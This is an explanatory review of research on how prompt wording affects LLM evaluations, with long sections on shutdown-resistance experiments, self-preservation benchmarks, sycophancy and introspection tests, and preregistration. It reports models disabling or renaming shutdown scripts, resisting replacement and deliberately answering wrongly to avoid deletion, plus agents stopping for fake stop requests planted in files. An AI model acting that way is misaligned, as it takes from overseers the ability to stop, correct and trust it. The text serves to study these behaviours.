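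Using human labels to choose a prompt is a weaker safeguard than using them to correct its mistakes. In Baumann and colleagues' study, picking the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the error rate by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Cummins tested the same idea on silicon samples by choosing the best configuration on half of the people and trying it on the other half. With the two psychological scales, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the true figure was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the true figure was 0.357. With the 500 ANES respondents, its score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Forty-odd people are too few to choose among 252 configurations, because the top scorer is likely to be the one that best fits the noise.

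A sample also corrects only what the researcher compares with it. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the human totals within each party, which removed the exaggerated party gap by construction, but the correlations between a person's answers to different questions were still wrong. The sample can't correct mistakes that the human annotators share, and it is weak evidence about other groups of people or later versions of the model. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can amplify a sample of real ones but not fully replace it. That weakens the case for simulating people who are hard to reach, because the researcher must still reach some of them.

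### When a prompt can be wrong

Researchers who simulate survey respondents can check their results against human data. If one framing of a survey question gives a simulated party gap of 60 points and another gives 35, they can look up the gap among real voters. If it is 30, both framings are wrong, and the first is much worse. Researchers who study a model's own disposition have nothing comparable to a human-labelled sample. When a new wording of the trolley problem changed GPT-4o's answers, a multiverse analysis could show only that the answers differed, because there was no outside figure to show which were closer to the model's real view.

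The benchmark also shows that agreement between prompts is weak evidence of accuracy. On two of the three items, Crainic and colleagues' specifications nearly always agreed on which party was further to the left. A researcher who reported the average of all the specifications would have followed good practice but still overstated the partisan gap by a factor of about two, and the error was visible only in comparison with the ANES. A survey of prompts about risk-taking or political leaning could have a bias of the same size in every specification without it showing in the curve.

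## Shutdown resistance: self-preservation or unclear instructions?

To learn whether a language model is disposed to avoid shutdown, researchers have to put it in situations where shutdown gets in the way of something and record what it does. In the best-known experiment of this kind, adding one instruction reduced the rate at which two models resisted shutdown from around 90% to 2% or less.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

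Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish first published the experiment in 2025. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a small program to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the program again would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance because it had disabled the script.

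OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt also asked the model to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

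A writer could cite the same study for a sabotage rate of 97%, 72%, 2% or 0%. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which covers the legal side of stopping AI agents, reports over 100,000 trials and sabotage in up to 97% of runs for some models, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, well above Thorstad's 72%. The two figures probably come from different versions of the prompt, since Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SURVAIVAL* that the placement of the instruction also changed how often models sabotaged the shutdown.

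### Changing the instructions step by step

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, rebuilt the experiment in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and only then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. Making that request would prevent the model from submitting its answers, so its instructions conflicted. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

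| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may appear, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, plus a statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that the operators will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

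They also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with 500 episodes per version. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown under the two versions that stated the precedence, and both always complied when the shutdown came after the work. (With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and with none in 500, about 0.6%.)

The 7% covers only the episodes in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as non-compliance, whereas Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful sabotage. Many of Gemini's actions in the other 93% of episodes were fairly innocent, such as submitting answers early, saving results or reading the script. But even with the warning, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it.

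The prompt that raised compliance from 84% to 100% also made two changes at once. It stated which instruction took precedence, and it told the model to keep requesting problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes replied without running anything, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The strict measure had counted those replies as non-compliance. Some of the improvement therefore came from explaining how to comply, which has little to do with priorities or self-preservation.

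When they tried the original team's strengthened instructions in their own set-up, those instructions worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Two prompts that both put shutdown first can evidently have different effects. They also left Grok 4 out of their comparison, although it was the one model in Thorstad's account that mostly ignored a plain instruction to comply. For o3, that instruction had already cut resistance to 2%, so there was little resistance left to explain.

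### What the critics and the defenders can each claim

The critics argue that behaviour this sensitive to instructions is weak evidence of a survival drive. If a model had a strong drive to keep running, a sentence about priorities should not remove all resistance, least of all when the operators are about to wipe the model. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that its resistance came from uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This uncertainty appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one, though there were far fewer of the latter.

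*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which Rajamanoharan and Nanda later helped write, turns the argument into a general test. Under this test, a behaviour that disappears when the task's priorities are clarified was probably an artefact of unclear instructions. This inference seems too quick, because an instruction can also override a real motive. The hypothetical model M would stop gambling if the prompt told it always to take the $50, but that would not show that M had never been inclined to take risks.

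The last row of the table is better evidence for the critics, because its condition removes the conflict without adding an instruction. A model with a survival drive should resist shutdown after finishing its work as well as before, but the three models never resisted after finishing in 2,000 episodes.

The prompt that threatened to wipe the model kept the sentence about precedence, and compliance with that sentence in place was already 100%. The result shows that the threat did not overcome a clear instruction, but not whether a threat adds to resistance when the instructions are less clear. The original study came closer to testing this. According to Zhang and colleagues, telling a model that it would never run again modestly raised sabotage in models that already showed it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

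The defenders reply that the tendency without the extra sentence matters because users will not always foresee the conflict and write it. A sentence about shutdown also does not stop a model from, say, taking computing resources that it needs for its task. Grok 4's behavior shows that even a reasonable instruction may not be enough. *The Law of Stop* similarly describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs".

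Defenders also say their worry doesn't depend on models having a survival drive. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A model that disables a script to finish its maths problems fits this argument well. The published version of the original study is even titled *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. So the two sides largely agree about what causes the resistance but disagree about how worrying the resistance is.

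Critics and defenders disagree about where the goal comes from. Critics expect that if it comes only from the prompt, a developer can give a general rule priority over it, such as that the user's wishes always come first. Defenders doubt that a general rule will cover cases that nobody listed. The experiment can't settle this, because the instructions that worked mentioned shutdown by name.

Whether the original finding holds depends on which claim it is used to support. One claim is that models often interfere with shutdown when they have a task and no instruction about shutdown. A prompt that adds such an instruction is not an equivalent wording, and the finding stands for at least three models from 2025. The other claim is that models resist shutdown against clear instructions, and the added sentences are a fair test of that. Under the clearest wordings, Grok 4 still resisted at a rate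 of 2%, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw no resistance in the models they tested. The original rate did not hold in any of these models.

### One prompt can show that it happens

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence: that a model can resist shutdown, that it often does, and that it does so for a particular reason.

A single prompt is enough to show that shutdown resistance can occur, if the researcher runs it often enough to rule out a fluke. GPT-5 resisted shutdown under the original prompt, and results from reworded prompts cannot refute that.

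Such a result is weaker evidence if researchers tried many prompts to get it, because with enough attempts they can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour. The original team has said that it found shutdown resistance on about the second set-up it tried, which is stronger evidence than finding it after two hundred attempts. But the reported rates would look the same in both cases. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its work, acknowledges a general criticism of safety research, that researchers find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so its prevalence in ordinary use remains unclear.

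### A rate needs a defined range of prompts

To say how often models resist shutdown, a researcher has to specify which situations the rate covers. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) specified theirs by inserting a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks. They then recorded each model's next response. Their six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. They inserted each request at ten points in 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, which made 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could also check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the operator.

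Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest single rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Results still varied widely between the prompts behind these averages. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of tests overall but in 18.2% of those with the plain request to stop. On the command-line tasks, it failed to comply in 21.6% of tests when the request came near the start of the recording and 2.9% when it came near the end. A researcher who tested only one request at one point in the recording could have reported a very different rate depending on which they chose.

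The signature check made a bigger difference. In earlier runs without it, non-compliance on the command-line tasks was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi K3 and 23.0% for Fable 5, which complied every time in the runs with the check. This may not be resistance to shutdown, because an agent that can't verify a request has good reason to suspect an attacker. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually complied with genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. When agents can't verify requests, a low rate of resistance may therefore partly reflect a tendency to trust requests too readily.

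The test covers only whether a model stops when asked, and only in software work. An agent that persuaded its operator not to ask would count as fully compliant.

### Prompt changes as causal tests

Some of the agents that did not comply wrote that the request looked suspicious, while others wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry. But the reason a model gives may not be the cause of its behaviour. To find the cause, researchers change one feature of the situation and keep the rest fixed. As AISI explains, if a clarifying instruction stops the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the behaviour becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with those of its operators, broader misalignment is more likely.

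*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the study behind that summary, argues that such changes reveal more about causes than absolute rates do. Suppose a new model rarely interferes with shutdown procedures. It may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or it may leave alone any process that people have set up. Both explanations predict the same low rate, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. One way to tell them apart is to vary whether interfering would save the model.

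The preregistered study independently varied 12 features of the situation across 11 environments and 23 models, in about 629,000 runs. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning that they changed what the model could gain by breaking the rules. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, did not. The two groups explained roughly equal shares of the behaviour, although a different list of features could have given a different split. Goal conflicts had the expected effect fairly consistently, and threats less so. Whether breaking the rules would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not simply calculating consequences.

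A causal test can mislead if the researcher chose the starting prompt because it produced the behaviour. Suppose a researcher tries twenty set-ups that threaten the model, whose true rates of resistance average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The researcher keeps the set-up with the highest rate, which will be about 35%, and writes a version without the threat. If the threat makes no difference and the new version is effectively another random draw from the same distribution, its expected rate is 20%. The 15-point drop would be regression to the mean, but it could be mistaken for evidence of self-preservation. A smaller edit preserves more of what made the chosen set-up unusual, so the expected drop is smaller.

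Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They had to adjust their own environments because the first versions produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, but they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and random models. The same caution applies to the critics of the shutdown experiment, who started from a set-up already known to produce resistance. Any rewording would probably have lowered the rate of resistance somewhat, though regression to the mean alone is unlikely to have brought it to zero.

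Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, class the original shutdown experiment as confounded and highly sensitive to the prompt. They built seven computer tasks in which the agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as tampering with a shutdown control or moving credits out of another team's budget. Each task had eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. (Two of the versions permitted it, so not all of these runs broke a rule.)

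| Change to the task | Change in shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Saying that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Adding a threat to the agent's existence | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

This pattern fits the unfinished-task explanation better than a survival drive. The shortcut was most common when models couldn't finish without it, although even then they took it in only 37 of 210 runs. In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases clearly supported by the transcripts, the models had tried the official procedure first. Unclear instructions also mattered, raising the count from 4 to 14 in 210 runs, an increase of 4.8 points. The result for the existential threat is less certain because there were few shortcuts to compare. A threat that doubled the rate from 2%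 to 4% would probably have gone unnoticed.

It can also be hard to know what a change to the prompt has changed. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) give this as the main caveat to such changes in *Why did my model do that?*, though they consider them by far their most effective way to test a motive. They also found that one cause can hide another. In a whistleblowing experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until they had removed several stronger motives. A single change with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the changed feature doesn't matter.

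### SURVAIVAL: self-preservation in 142 scenarios

Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often AI agents act to preserve themselves, and why. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. They count as self-preservation any attempt by the agent to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

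Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also varied by decision and was highest (69%) when the agent had to give up access or computing power. The rate was near the middle when the agent had to accept shutdown, the decision earlier researchers studied most.

The 26.4% includes agents that hesitated or protested before complying, and agents that handed the decision back to the person. Handing the decision back accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases and may sometimes be sensible. The overall rate falls to about 18% if it includes only episodes in which the required step did not happen. Both rates describe difficult situations rather than typical work, because the 46 basic scenarios combine eight pressures towards self-preservation, including permanent deletion and the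 absence of anyone to review the agent's actions.

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed to comply with at most 1.1% of verifiable stop requests, took the shortcut in 16.7% of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, and showed self-preservation in 64% of episodes here. These figures are compatible because each covers different behaviour in a different range of situations, and none of them is the model's general rate of self-preservation.

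To study causes, Zhang and colleagues lowered one pressure at a time in 12 of the scenarios. Lowering the stakes for the agent from permanent deletion to a restricted mode had the largest effect. The share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the required outcome fell from 24% to 12%.

The reasons agents gave also changed. With lower stakes, the share of episodes in which the agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Ensuring that the work would get done without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left those that cited the agent's fate unchanged. This is fairly good evidence of two separate causes, because general confusion about the instructions would not produce such selective changes.

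Changing who would be harmed gave further support for both. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their own deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But agents also acted to protect other people. A coding agent that had to delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes normally, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Self-preservation in the broad sense therefore includes some behaviour that mainly protects others.

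The evidence for the effect of the stakes is limited. Lowering them meant rewriting several sentences, so the drop can't be attributed to the threat of deletion alone. The 12 scenarios also share one plot, in which the agent finds a problem it can fix only by accepting its own deactivation or restriction.

Earlier findings on this pressure conflicted. Hopman and colleagues found that a deletion threat raised scheming in Gemini 3 Pro under one modified system message, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no clear effect of an existential threat. They had measured different behaviour in different models and environments, so it was unclear which difference explained the conflict. Zhang and colleagues applied the same changes to 15 models and showed that the choice of model alone could explain it. Lowering the stakes cut outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 points in Claude Haiku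 5.5 but hardly changed it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This may help explain why the existential threat had no clear effect in *Instrumental Choices*. Two Gemini models, one of them Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of its 86 shortcuts, so its pooled results depended heavily on a model that seems to respond little to threats. If Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had included more models like Claude Haiku 5.5, they might have found that the threat mattered.

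## Rewording tests of honesty, sycophancy and introspection

Researchers have reworded the shutdown experiment many times, but few have done the same for tests of honesty, sycophancy or introspection. Most of the existing checks are small, and several are in appendices. Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in results between prompts comes from the model and how much from the scoring.

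### Twenty-six variations on seven prompts

In July 2026, a small team on an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording the prompts in tests of model behavior changes the results. They took two prompts from a test of honesty, two from a test of whether models try to persuade people, and three from their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each prompt in 26 ways, including adding typos and changing the formatting, tone, sentiment or framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and other models scored the replies.

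The results did not support the team's expectations that more capable models would vary less and that deeper changes of wording would matter more than surface ones. A variation's effect on one model or test usually did not appear on the others.

An inconsistent effect can still be real, so the team compared how much scores changed under new wordings with how much they changed when the same prompt was repeated. On sycophancy, scores for nearly all the models changed more with new wordings than with repeats. The same was true of most models on honesty and persuasion, though less clearly.

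Sycophancy scores rose fairly consistently when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. They rose more in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models produced most of that trend. The team admitted to picking this result out of many. If they checked 26 variations on three tests, about four of the 78 effects would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because earlier research had found that hypothetical framing can get models past their safeguards. But a hypothetical prompt is arguably not an equivalent wording, because a model that praises an imaginary bad poem misleads nobody and could still be frank with real poets.

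The study is too small to show much more. The standard error of a share is up to 25 percentage points when it is based on four yes-or-no scores, and up to 11 when it is based on 20. A new wording might therefore have to change a model's score on a single prompt by more than 50 points to be distinguishable from chance. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they could not move far in one direction. The inconsistent results may reflect the small samples as much as the models, and seven base prompts are too few to represent three dispositions.

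### Detecting an injected thought

Tests of introspection measure whether a model can report its own internal state. Lindsey (2025) told Anthropic's Claude models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their "minds" on some trials. On those trials, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Claude reported an injection on some of these trials and very rarely on the others, which Lindsey took as evidence of introspection.

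Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, could not repeat this on Claude because the version Lindsey tested isn't available outside Anthropic, so they tested five open models. They used two prompts with almost the same content. One gave the explanation as a single instruction, and the other as a conversation in which the assistant says "Ok" before the trial begins. The Llama models reproduced Lindsey's pattern under both prompts, Qwen-3-32B only under the single instruction, and Qwen-2.5-72B under neither. A researcher who had tested Qwen-3-32B with only the conversational prompt would have concluded that it can't detect injected thoughts.

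As with shutdown resistance, one prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the test is sound and luck is ruled out. Qwen-3-32B's failure under the second prompt therefore doesn't cancel its success under the first. But such a result is weaker if researchers searched for a set-up that works. Singh and colleagues tried between 12 and 60 combinations of injection strength and location for each model and reported the most accurate one. They reran it with more samples first, which rules out luck, but the result still describes the most favourable setting.

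They also set no numerical threshold for a successful reproduction. Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection in 36% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. They count the Llama models as successes in one appendix, but write in another that Llama-3.1-8B does not clearly reproduce the effect.

Their larger objection is that the test is unsound. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought on 49% of these trials, compared with 11% of the real injections and none of the ordinary controls. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they failed to tell the two cases apart. With the conversational prompt, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. Every model that passed the original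 test under some wording failed this harder version, so the negative result held up better under rewording than the positive one.

### Agents with nothing to do

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave AI agents a folder of public-service records and an open instruction such as "Do what you want." Across ten models, the agents read the records in 97% of these runs but created a file or other output, or set themselves a task, in only 19%.

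To see how much this depended on the exact wording, they reworded two of the instructions in two ways each and reran two small models in four scenarios. They ran each of the 32 combinations ten times, for 320 runs in total. The table shows the lowest and highest share of productive runs across the four scenarios.

| Wording | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 90–100% | 0–10% |
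| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 80–100% | 0–50% |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 30–50% | 0–20% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 70–90% | 0–30% |

Llama was more productive than Qwen in all 16 matched pairs of cells, but the size of its lead varied from 20 to 100 points. Each model's type of output was also consistent. Llama's files were all boilerplate, while Qwen wrote no boilerplate and the files it did write agreed with the records.

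The rates are much less stable. In the education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs when the prompt was "Do what you want.", in no runs with one rewording, and in every run with the other. Kozachek and Srivastava also report that agents probed the limits of their environment 60% less often when the agents had records to read, but they claim this figure only for their exact prompts. In an empty environment, rewording the prompt cut one model's probing from about three turns per run to almost none.

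Wording may not explain all of this. In the governance scenario, Llama was productive in 8 of 15 runs (53%) under the original "Do what you want." and in 80% to 100% under its two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt, all 15 runs were productive. That increase is unlikely to be luck, so something else may have changed between the sessions, as apparently happened when GPT-4o's trolley answers shifted within nine days. The two "no task" sentences are a safer comparison because they were tested in the same batches of runs. Llama was productive in 17 of 40 runs under the first and 32 of 40 under the second, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

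### "About" time or "involving" time

Sometimes a change of wording makes little difference. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models give very similar replies to open-ended requests, which they called an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors for time, and the replies formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

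Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, retested this with 15 mostly newer models. They used the prompt printed in the original paper, "Write a metaphor about time". The original paper had misreported its prompt, which had "involving" instead of "about" in the released prompt file and data. They therefore ran both versions on the 13 models still available, with 650 replies to each version.

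Most measures gave very similar results under the two wordings, "about" and "involving". One clustering method found ten groups of replies under each. Another found 13 under "about" and eight under "involving", but Schaeffer and colleagues consider that weak evidence. Replies pooled across models were slightly more varied under "involving", but individual models showed no similar shift. The check covered one topic and two of their five lines of evidence.

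The claim that the replies form two clusters failed for reasons unrelated to the wording. Of the replies that the original team had collected with "involving", 90% used the river metaphor and only 3% used weaving. The river also appeared in 81% of the new replies to "about". The replies therefore do concentrate on one metaphor, but the second cluster hardly existed even in the original data.

Larger changes to the prompt did matter. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety across all models, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant change. This prompt is a fair test of Jiang and colleagues' further claim that the remedy has to come from training, but it isn't an equivalent wording for testing a claim about what models write by default.

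### One answer, two scores

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature comes from rigid scoring. They found that Gemma-2's scores varied far less across prompts when a second model judged the answers.

One of their six benchmarks asks questions about stories and scores each reply by the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The score is

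F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If the reference is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years", only "years" matches. That is half the words in each answer, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A judge that compares meaning would mark the reply correct. The first and third replies below extend this example.

| Reply | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It took 50 years | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fifty years | 0.50 | Yes |
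| 60 years | 0.50 | No |

A template that leads the model to spell out numbers or write whole sentences will lower the model's score without changing any of its answers. This benchmark's templates encouraged such differences in wording, since one imitated a gritty crime story and another asked the model to whisper its reply. The scoring rule also gives a correct reply and a wrong one the same 0.5.

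Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem when the researcher scores a model by the probability it gives each answer option. One template asked for replies in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this template will start with "I", so the probability that it starts with A or B is probably a poor measure of its choice.

Two further results support the argument. On a maths benchmark, where the scoring rule already recognised equivalent expressions, the rule and the judge gave similarly stable results. When Hua and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B, an older model, the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 2, which suggests that the judge's stable results are not just due to newer models being less sensitive to prompt wording.

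However, an average score can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. Human annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 86% of the school science questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52%. The average moved little because changing the template turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

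### Do dispositions work the same way?

A better scoring rule can fix only the scores of replies that were misread. Some replies in earlier sections were misread, such as safety refusals that looked like moral objections to pulling the lever. But GPT-4o also gave plain "no" answers to the trolley problem that became "yes" when the prompt described the scenario, and no judge could score those as the same answer.

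The way gains and losses cancel out on knowledge tests may not carry over to tests of disposition either. There is no particular reason to expect a harmless rewording to make answers on a knowledge test more or less accurate overall. But it can push most answers on a test of disposition in the same direction, as hypothetical framing did with sycophancy, which changes the average as well as individual answers.

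*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a task without right answers. Each model suggested uses for a plastic bottle under ten prompts, 100 times per prompt. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality instead of matching them to a reference answer. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, so how sensitive the same replies look to the prompt depends on what the researcher measures. The 36% overstates the effect of equivalent wordings, because half of the prompts used deliberate strategies such as a creative persona.

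*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated phrasing from content in testing whether newer models would deal with a person or animal in little danger before an object about to be damaged. One scene, for example, had a healthy dog and an e-book reader in five centimetres of water. Across the scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal first in 31% of replies and Qwen3.5-27B in 47%, while four human raters never did. When a sturdy object replaced the person or animal, the models generally chose the vulnerable object first, so a general inability to compare physical risks doesn't explain these choices.

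They also edited the models' written reasoning. When they neutralised statements that people or animals come before property, three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. Paraphrasing those statements had no such effect. The drop here therefore depended on the statements' content, not their phrasing, although the paraphrases changed the reasoning and not the prompt.

The choices also varied when the prompt stayed the same. When Li and colleagues sent each prompt four times, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched sides at least once on 35% of prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 8%.

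### Do newer models vary less?

Older studies disagree about whether larger models are more stable across prompts. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites research in which they generally were, but warns that such estimates can depend on how the researcher evaluates the replies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 study of Llama 2 in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model. The 70B model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

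Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Brittlebench* by altering the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
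|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The typo results support Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that leading commercial models are about as susceptible as open ones, but stray characters did far more harm to the smallest model in the table than to the two commercial ones. Few researchers would choose a prompt full of typos, so the typo results are weak evidence about researcher degrees of freedom. Paraphrases are the closest match to a researcher's choice of wording, and they hardly affected any model except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy phrasing may have made some questions easier. Each figure is the worst result from several alterations, each run only once, so noise inflates it somewhat.

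More capable models seem better at handling odd formats. Letter labels left Llama-2-7B guessing in the Moral Machine control experiment but hardly affected Llama-3.1-70B, and that kind of failure should become rarer as models improve. But Llama-3.1-70B still seemed to have no settled preference between the young and the old, and a more capable model may not have one either. Newer models can also differ sharply. For example, partisan vocabulary changed GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers far more often than those of the other closed models.

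## Fixing prompts and models before the data are collected

A researcher who reports all 24 versions of the risk experiment has still chosen which 24 to run. After seeing the results, they could strengthen the case that model M takes more risks than model N by dropping the pension-fund wording, or weaken it by adding more wordings about cautious institutions. Readers would probably accept either list. Thomas and colleagues therefore reject multiverse analysis as a sufficient safeguard, because agreement across hand-picked specifications does not limit how large the error could be in the specifications left out.

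The usual remedy is preregistration, which commits the researcher to a published plan. Medical researchers have registered trials on ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000, and psychologists took up the practice later. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), an early preregistered study of language models, registered all its materials and analysis plans, then ran each item 1,000 times on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open model.

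### A template for experiments on models

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template with fields for choices that rarely arise with human participants. The table uses invented entries to show how a researcher might complete it for M and N.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Models | M and N, with exact version names and dates of access |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 500 tokens per reply |
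| Prompts | Full text of the four wordings and the stock system message |
| Pilot history | Eleven wordings tried on M and six on N; M was bolder in most |
| Main outcome | M's rate of gambling minus N's, with a 95% interval |
| Non-answers | Resend once, then count as a separate category |
| Robustness | Run and report all 24 specifications |
| Stages | If both models take the flip in over 90% of pilot offers, lower the prize to $100 |
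| Sharing | All raw replies and code; data collection has not begun |

Vaccaro wants the first field to contain a full identifier such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" is too vague. For an open model, the researcher also gives the exact weights file and any rounding applied to the weights. The date matters because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as probably happened when GPT-4o's answers to trolley problems shifted within nine days.

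Before collecting data, researchers must write every prompt into the study plan word for word, including system messages and examples, because a paraphrase would leave room to adjust the wording later. They must also decide how to treat non-answers, since that choice can determine whether one model looks bolder or more cautious than another. If a separate model scores the replies, the plan must also include its version and prompt.

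The pilot history covers how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't consider it misconduct to try fifteen prompts before settling on one, but readers need to know, since the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. In the robustness field, the researcher commits to reporting every model and prompt variant on the registered list, including those that gave null or contrary results, and so can't report only three hand-picked models.

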